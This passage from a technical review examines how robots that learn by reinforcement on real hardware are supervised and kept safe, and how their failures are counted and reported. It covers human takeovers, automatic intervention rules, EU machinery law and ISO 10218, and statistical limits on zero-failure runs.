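Luo and colleagues measure human effort as the share of time steps under the operator's control, averaged over 20 episodes. In the tasks they plot, this share falls to zero during training. The takeovers also become shorter, changing from long demonstrations to brief corrections. With HG-DAgger, the share does not fall consistently.

Success rates in later tests support the view that the robot became safer. The falling intervention rate would not prove this by itself, since an operator may also become more tolerant or less attentive. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success. These successes follow states from which the policy alone might have failed, so the critic overestimates the value of those states.

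The main results plot the takeover rate but give no totals for takeovers, collisions or broken parts. As evidence that training was gentle, the researchers note that the computer started normally after the robot had assembled it. They credit the compliant controller with making random exploration safe enough, but they did not test the system without it, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the controller and how much from the operator.

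### What a supervisor costs

An operator who takes over less often still has to watch the robot the whole time. *Q-OIL* (2026), which trains corrections to a frozen vision-language-action model, is unusual in counting takeovers. While a robot learned to assemble a bag, the operator took over 36 times and controlled 25.2% of the steps with a standard method, compared with 17 times and 18.1% with Q-OIL. The operator had to watch every step in both cases.

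Supervising the robot probably becomes harder as it improves, because people can easily miss the rare moment when they need to intervene during long uneventful stretches. Liu, Yu and colleagues list fatigue, inconsistent response times and labour costs among the drawbacks of HIL-SERL. *HIL-UMI* (2026) notes that the need for physical robots and operators limits how many people can contribute corrections in parallel, and in how many places.

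One person could look after several robots if the only job were to tidy up after failures, since a robot that has dropped a cube can wait a few minutes. But a supervisor who is resetting one robot cannot stop another within two seconds to prevent a collision. Sharing supervisors therefore saves money only if physical limits already make an unwatched collision acceptable.

### PARTS: practising only the steps that fail

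Robots can also need less supervision because they practise less. A long task succeeds only if every step does, so if step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the whole task succeeds with a probability of roughly

$$p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_N.$$

If a task's three steps succeed 95%, 95% and 40% of the time, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time. Raising only the last step to 80% doubles that to 72%. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in PARTS, a system described in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*. A frozen vision-language-action model carries out the whole task, and a small second policy adds bounded corrections only during the steps that usually fail, which last 3 to 15 seconds each. The corrections change only the relevant parts of the action, such as how far the gripper closes, so the robot explores briefly and in few dimensions.

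People identify the weak steps and define success for each. AI coding agents then write programs that switch the corrections on, judge the result and reset the scene when the robot can. Nobody steers the robot during practice.

The robots practised plugging in a cable for 29 minutes and sorting Lego bricks for 17 minutes. Success at the full cable task rose from 50% to 95%, and the share of bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. Su and colleagues also report that full-task success on a two-armed robot rose from 32% to 61%, but these figures seem to average two different measures. Scores on a task that involved putting earbuds into a case rose from 10% to 40%, and averaging these with the Lego scores gives 32% and 61%. Each result comes from 20 test episodes.

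A person still had to pull a seated earbud out of its case, which the robot's hardware could not do, and pick up any earbuds that fell on the floor. The results include no count of these resets or of collisions. The practice times exclude physical resets, so they understate how long someone had to be there.

Convenient resets can make the learned behaviour worse. To save time, the robot often restarted from almost the same position just before the difficult step. It could then learn a correction that worked from there but not from the more varied positions it reached during the full task. PARTS addresses this by periodically training new correction policies on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failed ones. HIL-SERL avoided a different reset problem by defining success as inserting the memory card fully without engaging its lock, so that it was easy to pull out again.

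### FIND: choosing a task that needs no reset

Instead of restoring the scene after each attempt, a robot can look for something else to practise. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, gave a Franka arm eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, a general-purpose AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at a photograph of the table and identifies the tasks that are now possible. The system, FIND, then chooses among them at random, with weights

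$$w_i=\max(\epsilon,\;1-\hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the recent success rate on task $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum. The AI model also judges success by comparing photographs from before and after the attempt.

In one six-hour run, the robot completed 456 episodes, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven the objects were hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Over five runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%.

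Fang and colleagues do not report collisions or damage, and the system could miss some collisions because before-and-after photographs do not show whether the arm hit the drawer on the way to closing it. FIND's weights could also make collisions and damage more common, because they favor the tasks where the robot fails most. If two tasks are possible, with success rates of 90% and 40%, the robot fails in 35% of attempts when it chooses evenly and in 53% with FIND's weights. Favoring the harder task is a good way to learn with cubes and a mug, but not if failures break things.

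### Collective Experience Learning: 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, in which up to 96 robots share one policy. People first train the policy with demonstrations and corrections, and after that it learns only from what the robots do on their own.

When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the end. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, usually keeps the ten closest matches, and trains the policy more often on the actions in them. A robot that fumbles a box lid can learn from others that handled the same situation well. The policy never imitates actions from failed attempts.

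Success at packing a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3–99.2% of attempts on two robots that had not collected training data.

This required no corrections in the second stage, but it did require a lot of other human work. The fleet collected 9,834 episodes, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026), and operators had to label the outcomes and reset the scenes. The same article reports 30 faults on 22 robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* puts the average time between faults at 22 minutes, so the run probably lasted about 11 hours. If every episode needed a reset, operators would have reset a scene somewhere in the fleet about every four seconds on average.

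Those figures also work out to roughly one fault per robot every 35 hours of operation. Faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time, because the other robots kept working while one restarted. This is good evidence that a large fleet can keep learning despite breakdowns. The totals do not separate collisions from other faults, so they are not an accident rate.

### Replacing the operator with geometric rules

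Liu, Yu and colleagues examined why operators intervene in HIL-SERL and wrote rules to intervene automatically. They found three main reasons: the arm hovers around one spot, it moves away from the target because the critic is wrong, or it is about to hit or get caught on an obstacle. Their system, AutoSERL, published in July 2026, uses these rules and needs a single demonstration.

1. A window of consecutive points slides along the demonstrated path as the episode proceeds. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, a motion planner moves the gripper to within 5 millimetres of it.
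2. If the gripper makes less than 5 millimetres of progress along the path in 20 steps while close to the object, the system assumes that it is stuck. It moves the gripper back to a safe point and replays the demonstrated movement from there.
3. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches both rules off so that the policy can improve on the demonstration.

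The third rule matters because the demonstration may be slow. For plug insertion, the recorded path took 99 steps and the learned policy needed 54. On a drawer task, leaving the rules on made performance peak and then decline.

The table gives the shortest training time after which each system succeeded in all 50 tests.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
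| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

The rules therefore guided learning about as well as a person did, at least when the objects always started in the same place. They are weaker as a safety measure. They keep the arm away from obstacles only because the demonstrator did, so they cannot react to a hand or a box that appears later. The arm can also stray 2 centimetres before the first rule responds, and after the third rule takes effect, only the workspace box and the step limits constrain the arm. Removing the replayed recovery but keeping the sliding window made learning worse than having no interventions, because the window could guide the arm into positions where it got stuck.

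AutoSERL still needs a person to mark each episode as a success or failure. The paper plots the number of automatic interventions, which falls during training, but does not count collisions or manual resets. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that one recorded path cannot cover tasks that fail in many ways. FARL's learned recovery policy covers more of these cases, but it needs demonstrations of failure.

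### Rules for robots that learn near people

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive as the law on machine safety on 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed the date. Manufacturers must follow the Directive until 19 January and the Regulation from the next day, with no overlap, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers.

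The Regulation adopted in 2023 requires an independent body to assess six categories of machinery. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists among them safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another category covers machines with such systems built in. These categories probably include a safety critic or recovery policy that the manufacturer relies on to keep people safe, but probably not a learning policy that only moves the arm while an ordinary speed limiter and stop circuit protect people. The Regulation's general requirements also forbid a self-evolving control system from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space, which makes something like a workspace box a legal duty.

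The main technical standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its use in a workplace, from integration and commissioning to maintenance and decommissioning (ISO, 2025). On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under the old Directive, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A manufacturer that follows them can therefore presume that its robot meets the legal requirements they cover.

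IBF Solutions describes several requirements that bear directly on a learning robot:

- Every installation needs an emergency stop, a protective stop that safety devices can trigger, and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less.
- Where people and robots share a space without a fence, the standard limits both force and pressure. It treats a clamped hand, which cannot move away, differently from an arm that the robot pushes aside.
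- Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard form a separate class with lighter requirements for their controls.

These functions work the same way whether an engineer programmed the movement or a policy is trying it for the first time. The risk assessment is harder for a learning robot, though. An engineer can check a programmed arm's path in advance, but has to assume that an exploring arm may make any movement its limits allow.

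The standard also requires far higher reliability than has been demonstrated for learned safeguards. By default, the protective stop and the speed limit must reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A learned failure detector would have to run for about three million hours without a dangerous failure to support that figure at 95% confidence by testing alone. The 96 robots together ran for about a thousand hours. Designers of conventional stop circuits can instead calculate reliability from tested components and duplicate the critical ones.

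ISO 10218 does not cover homes. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists consumer products, medical robots and service robots in public places among the exclusions from Part 1. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months and considers the relevant standards far from ready. A humanoid still learning in a kitchen would encounter children, pets and clutter, without the fixed workspace and trained operator used in nearly all the experiments described here.

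## How safety trades against the number of trials

Workspace limits, filters and supervisors reduce the harm that each trial can do. Running fewer trials reduces the overall risk too, since a robot that practises for 20 minutes has fewer chances to break something than one that practises for ten hours. But some of the fastest learning methods change the policy abruptly, and some of the safest learn slowly, so engineers often have to accept either more risk in each trial or more trials.

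### How to learn from fewer trials

The simplest way to reduce the number of trials is to reuse old data, as off-policy algorithms do, and update the critic from it many times between actions. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1 quadruped this way in *A Walk in the Park*. The robot made 20 decisions a second, and between decisions a laptop updated the critic 20 times and the policy once. The A1 learned to walk from scratch in about 20,000 steps, with nearly 400,000 critic updates. In the 2018 Minitaur experiment, a mechanically simpler robot needed about 160,000 steps.

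So many updates on so little data tend to make the critic overestimate rewards. The A1's algorithm, a version of soft actor-critic called DroQ, counters this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the critic during training, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside it on a steady scale. In simulation, plain soft actor-critic with 20 updates per step needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed. Combining a large group of critics into a cautious estimate cut that by about 5,000 steps, and layer normalisation alone cut it by more.

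Demonstrations help most when the robot earns a reward only for finishing the task. If random movements plug in a cable once in 1,000 attempts, the critic may have no success to learn from for hundreds of attempts. With 20 recorded successes in the replay buffer, the critic has examples before the robot moves. The RLPD algorithm combines demonstrations with the robot's own data in this way, and HIL-SERL builds on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) places RLPD among the main steps towards faster learning on hardware.

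A robot can also practise inside a world model. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) used the Dreamer algorithm, whose world model predicts both what happens next and the reward. The policy is trained on thousands of imagined sequences at once, each 16 steps long. For a quadruped that makes 20 decisions a second, each sequence covers 0.8 seconds, and the critic estimates the reward after that. Meanwhile, the real robot keeps moving and supplies new data to correct the model.

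*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to real data. It takes a real attempt, changes the actions slightly, and uses a video model to predict what the cameras would have recorded. Errors in these videos can make the critic overestimate the value of actions, so the system balances imagined successes against imagined failures and uses fewer of both while the policy is still uncertain.

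### Robot time from 2022 to 2026

The A1 in *A Walk in the Park* learned to walk with about 17 minutes of data, or 20 minutes including resets and other delays. It began with a minute of random actions. After ten minutes it took large steps but could not yet keep its balance, and after 15 it had settled into a more careful walk. Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment four times on flat ground and also trained the robot on a mattress, bark, a lawn and a hiking trail. They do not report the number of falls. In early trials they rewarded forward speed measured relative to the robot's own body, and the robot learned to dive onto its head.

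With Dreamer, an A1 that started on its back rolled over within five minutes, stood up 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. Soft actor-critic learned only to roll over in that time, and someone had to free the robot's legs when they locked. Two robot arms took 8 and 10 hours to learn to move objects between bins.

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) refined a vision-language-action model on eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg and potting a pool ball. The model proposes eight short sequences of actions, and a small second network adds a bounded correction to a copy of each. The robot carries out the sequence that the critic rates highest of the 16, and a person can take over at any time. Before refinement, the policies succeeded in an average of 20.5 of 30 test attempts. After an average of 19.1 minutes of practice, they succeeded in all 30 on every task. In follow-up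 tests without human takeovers, the robot still reached 30 out of 30 but needed substantially more steps, so the operator's work partly replaced robot time.

The table compares these results with RL-100 and SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL. The SERL times come from Gao and colleagues, and the RL-100 times come from a comparison in *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Task | Robot time | Preparation |
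|---|---|---|---|
| DroQ (2022) | Quadruped walking | 20 min | A reset policy from earlier work |
| Dreamer (2022) | Quadruped rolling over, standing and walking | 1 h | None |
| Dreamer (2022) | Arms moving objects between bins | 8–10 h | None |
| SERL (2024) | Assembly, cable routing, moving objects | 25–50 min | Demonstrations |
| RL-100 (2025) | Pouring, unscrewing, folding | 8–24.5 h | Demonstrations, included in the time |
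| EXPO-FT (2026) | Eight arm tasks | 14–35 min | A pretrained model and 10–40 demonstrations per task |
| WorldSample (2026) | Five arm tasks | 24–120 min | A pretrained video model and 20 demonstrations per task |

On the same five tasks, the HIL-SERL baseline took 83 minutes on average and reached 56% success, while WorldSample took about 65 minutes and reached 82%. WorldSample saved the most time on insertion, which took 30 minutes instead of 60, and little on picking and placing, which took 100 minutes instead of 110.

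### Failure rate and training time

If a robot fails on average $\lambda$ times per hour and trains for $T$ hours, the expected number of failures is

$$\mathbb{E}[F]=\lambda T.$$

A safety method can lower the failure rate $\lambda$ and still raise the training time $T$. For example, a fast method might train for two hours with 6 failures an hour, while a cautious one takes four hours with 0.5 failures an hour. The table also shows the total time for each method when every failure stops the robot for a repair.

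| | Fast method | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 12 | 2 |
| Total time with 5-minute repairs | 3 h | 4 h 10 min |
| Total time with 20-minute repairs | 6 h | 4 h 40 min |

The cautious method would have to train for 24 hours to cause as many failures as the fast one. It finishes sooner than the fast method if an average repair takes more than 12 minutes. Repairing the Open Ant's broken leg took about ten minutes, so repair time could plausibly determine which method is quicker.

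The failure rate usually changes during training, so $\lambda$ is an average. If the fast robot has ten of its failures in the first hour and two in the second, stopping an hour early prevents only two. Demonstrations and a good starting policy may therefore prevent more damage than a method that shortens the end of training. Wear and supervision, however, grow with training time even when nothing fails. Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of learning on hardware can wear a robot so much that it needs repair.

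### How caution can slow learning

A cautious robot may avoid the situations it could learn the most from. Ankile and colleagues describe a policy that succeeds 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures in a quarter of the starting positions. If the robot starts equally often from every position, it fails about 53% of the time in that quarter and 1% elsewhere. Avoiding the difficult quarter would cut the overall failure rate from 14% to 1%, but the robot would then collect almost no data about its remaining mistakes.

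The Mulligan method starts some practice episodes exactly where the policy has just failed and the rest in the least explored positions. In three real tasks and two simulated ones, this worked better than spreading the same number of supervised episodes evenly. This is good evidence that failures are informative, but the failures were mostly harmless, such as a misplaced nut. An operator also took over when necessary, so 98% of practice episodes still ended in success. Without an operator, or with a robot that breaks when it fails, the same strategy would increase the damage.

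Caution can also prevent the robot from learning the best policy, so SOOPER and SBSRL actively gather data to enlarge the set of permitted policies. The clearest hardware example of caution slowing learning comes from the A1 robot, where Recovery RL's critic kept the recovery policy in control for three-quarters of the steps.

Wu and colleagues filtered out rapid changes in the A1's commands to protect its motors, but a similar filter slowed learning when Smith and colleagues tried it in simulation. With such a filter, as with latency, the result of an action also depends on earlier actions.

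### How safety can speed learning up

Other restrictions make learning faster because they remove behaviour that teaches the robot nothing useful. The simulated A1 in *A Walk in the Park* made no progress when its joints could use their full range, but learned to walk when they had to stay near a resting pose. On the real robot, a lower resting pose also led to fewer failures. A simulated drone learned in 2.5 times fewer steps with a safety filter, and SLowRL reduced both learning time and failures. These comparisons of learning speed all come from simulation, where a reset takes no time, so they leave out the time a real robot saves by not having to be picked up or repaired.

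In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured how much time failures take on a real arm. The arm practised moving a cube into a tray and back, and a program logged the time, joint movement and human help for every attempt. In the first session, a successful attempt took 18 to 40 seconds, while a failed one could run to the 48-second limit. Failures took 242 of the 434 seconds of movement. In five later sessions, failures took 27% of the time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another.

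The second rule was to call a person after two failures in a row. It saved no robot time, because an attempt straight after a failure was about as likely to succeed as any other. The policies did not learn during these sessions, so the measurements show how much practice time failures can waste, but not how much faster a robot would learn without those failures.

A restriction can speed up learning or hinder it, depending on what it excludes. A quadruped learns little while it lies on the floor waiting for someone to lift it, so preventing falls is likely to save time. An arm that has to push a peg into a tight hole learns most while the peg is touching the edge of the hole, so a rule against contact would prevent it from learning the task.

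### When a fast learner is riskier

The A1 robot in *A Walk in the Park* updated its policy after almost every action, so it ran about 19,000 slightly different policies in 20 minutes. Engineers could not inspect each policy before the robot ran it, which they can do in a batch cycle.

Dong and colleagues report that updating the policy after every step needs the least data if enough computing power is available, but updating after an episode or a batch can better meet the safety requirements of deployment. Ankile and colleagues keep the policy fixed throughout each round of practice for a similar reason.

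However, Smith and colleagues found in simulation that learning was faster and more stable with updates after every step than with updates between episodes. The danger probably depends more on how far the policy moves when the critic is wrong than on how often it is updated. Smith and colleagues updated the critic 20 times for each policy update, the same ratio that prevented performance from collapsing on the three robots tested by As and colleagues. Training the critic more therefore seems a safer way to learn quickly than making larger changes to the policy. The evidence is indirect, since it concerns performance rather than accidents.

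A world model adds another risk. If it wrongly predicts that a fast swing will succeed, the policy can practise that swing thousands of times in the model before the robot first tries it. Fewer real trials also leave fewer chances to find the mistake without damage.

### Why published results are hard to compare

Papers define failure in different ways. SLowRL counts falls, collisions and joint-limit violations, while FARL counts the time steps spent in failure in its hardware experiments. Neither count shows whether anything broke. EXPO-FT reports successes and takeovers but does not count collisions or damage.

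The number of runs is often small. The learning curve for Dreamer's quadruped comes from a single run. *PhAIL* (2026), a survey and benchmark of real-robot testing, examined 13 papers on vision-language-action models and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real attempts.

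Robot time also leaves out much of the work. EXPO-FT's training steps, at ten a second, account for nearly all of its 19.1 minutes, so the figure evidently excludes resets as well as demonstrations. In a session that Ankile and colleagues timed, 104 minutes of recorded movement took about 5.2 hours. At the same ratio, 19 minutes of movement would take almost an hour. Ankile and colleagues also note that the papers on HIL-SERL and a similar system, ConRFT, show the share of time under human control only as a curve, without the number of takeovers or their total length.

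The range of starting positions can greatly change a method's success rate. In a simulated task, HIL-SERL reached 94% success when the object started in a narrow area and 2% when it started in a wide one. In EXPO-FT's tests, HIL-SERL succeeded in an average of only 5.5 of 30 attempts, although it had reached 100% in its own paper. Dong and colleagues attribute this gap largely to their wider range of starting positions. Both results are valid, but the same method should take a different amount of time to train in a laboratory with a fixed workbench than in one with a cluttered table.

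How much a safety method appears to help also depends on how well protected the baseline is. The A1 walked with restricted joints, a protective shell and, indoors, foam on the floor, so adding a recovery policy might have prevented few further breakages. SLowRL started from a deliberately fragile policy, which left many failures for any protection to prevent.

### What a run without failures proves

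If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
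|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A method that completes fifty episodes without a failure could therefore have a failure rate as high as about 6%. After $T$ hours without a failure, the same rule gives an upper limit of $3/T$ failures per hour. The cautious method in the earlier example would need six hours without a failure to demonstrate a rate below 0.5 per hour, but its whole training takes only four hours.

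*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure tests as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering. A simple version assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. A learning robot breaks this assumption because its policy keeps changing. A training run without failures therefore puts an upper bound only on the average failure rate of the policies that ran, and not on the failure rate of the policy after the next update.

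Trials also resemble one another. If the floor is dry all afternoon, 50 episodes are closer to one test of a dry floor than to 50 separate tests. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) allows for this by reducing the number of observations before it calculates a limit. Leaving out a correction specific to its dataset, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{l\ge1}\rho_l},$$

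where $\rho_l$ is the correlation between failures $l$ trials apart. If the correlation is 0.5 for neighbouring trials and halves with each further step, the sum is 1 and 50 trials count as about 17. The limit then rises from 6% to about 16%. In a run with no failures at all, engineers cannot measure the correlation and have to estimate it from other data.

No statistical correction covers conditions that the test left out. Telrandhe and Sharma's policy for placing the cube succeeded in all ten trials when a person set up each start by hand. In continuous practice, where each attempt began with the cube wherever the last one had left it, the same policy failed in 19 of 47 attempts. This 40% failure rate is well above 26%, the upper limit that ten trials without a failure seem to imply. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a shirt-folding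 policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts but, after the laboratory was reorganised, in none of eight from the same starting positions.

### What a complete report should state

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that researchers define success before testing, report the number of trials and the starting conditions, give a statistical analysis, and describe how the robot failed. They also advise alternating between the policies being compared without telling the evaluator which one is running. Their advice concerns finished policies, so the following list adapts it for a robot that learns on hardware, drawing on Telrandhe and Sharma's log and the accounting problems that Ankile and colleagues identify.

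| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure, how serious each kind is, and whether the count is of events, episodes or time steps | A single long collision can otherwise count once or many times |
| Hours of movement, number of episodes, and failures in each part of training | The reader can calculate the failure rate and check whether it fell |
| Total session time, repairs and replaced parts | Movement may be only a third of the session |
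| Number and length of takeovers and resets, and how long someone had to watch | Human work can replace robot time |
| Demonstrations, earlier training and any deliberate failures | These also cost time and can cause damage |
| Every protection used with each method, including the baseline | A well-protected baseline leaves few failures to prevent |
| Starting positions in training and in tests | A narrow range makes learning faster |
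| All runs, including any that someone stopped early, with a confidence interval for the failure rate | The successful runs alone would understate the risk |

A program can record much of this automatically. Telrandhe and Sharma's program writes one line per attempt and adds up the movement of all the joints as a rough measure of wear. In their later sessions, the robot-time clock stops while a person helps, and the program logs the human time separately.

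Harm is harder to log automatically. Kress-Gazit and colleagues have the evaluator fill in a form after each attempt, with questions such as whether the robot collided with anything. In a task where two arms flip and serve a pancake, evaluators recorded collisions in 2 of 17 attempts with one policy and in none of 18 with another.
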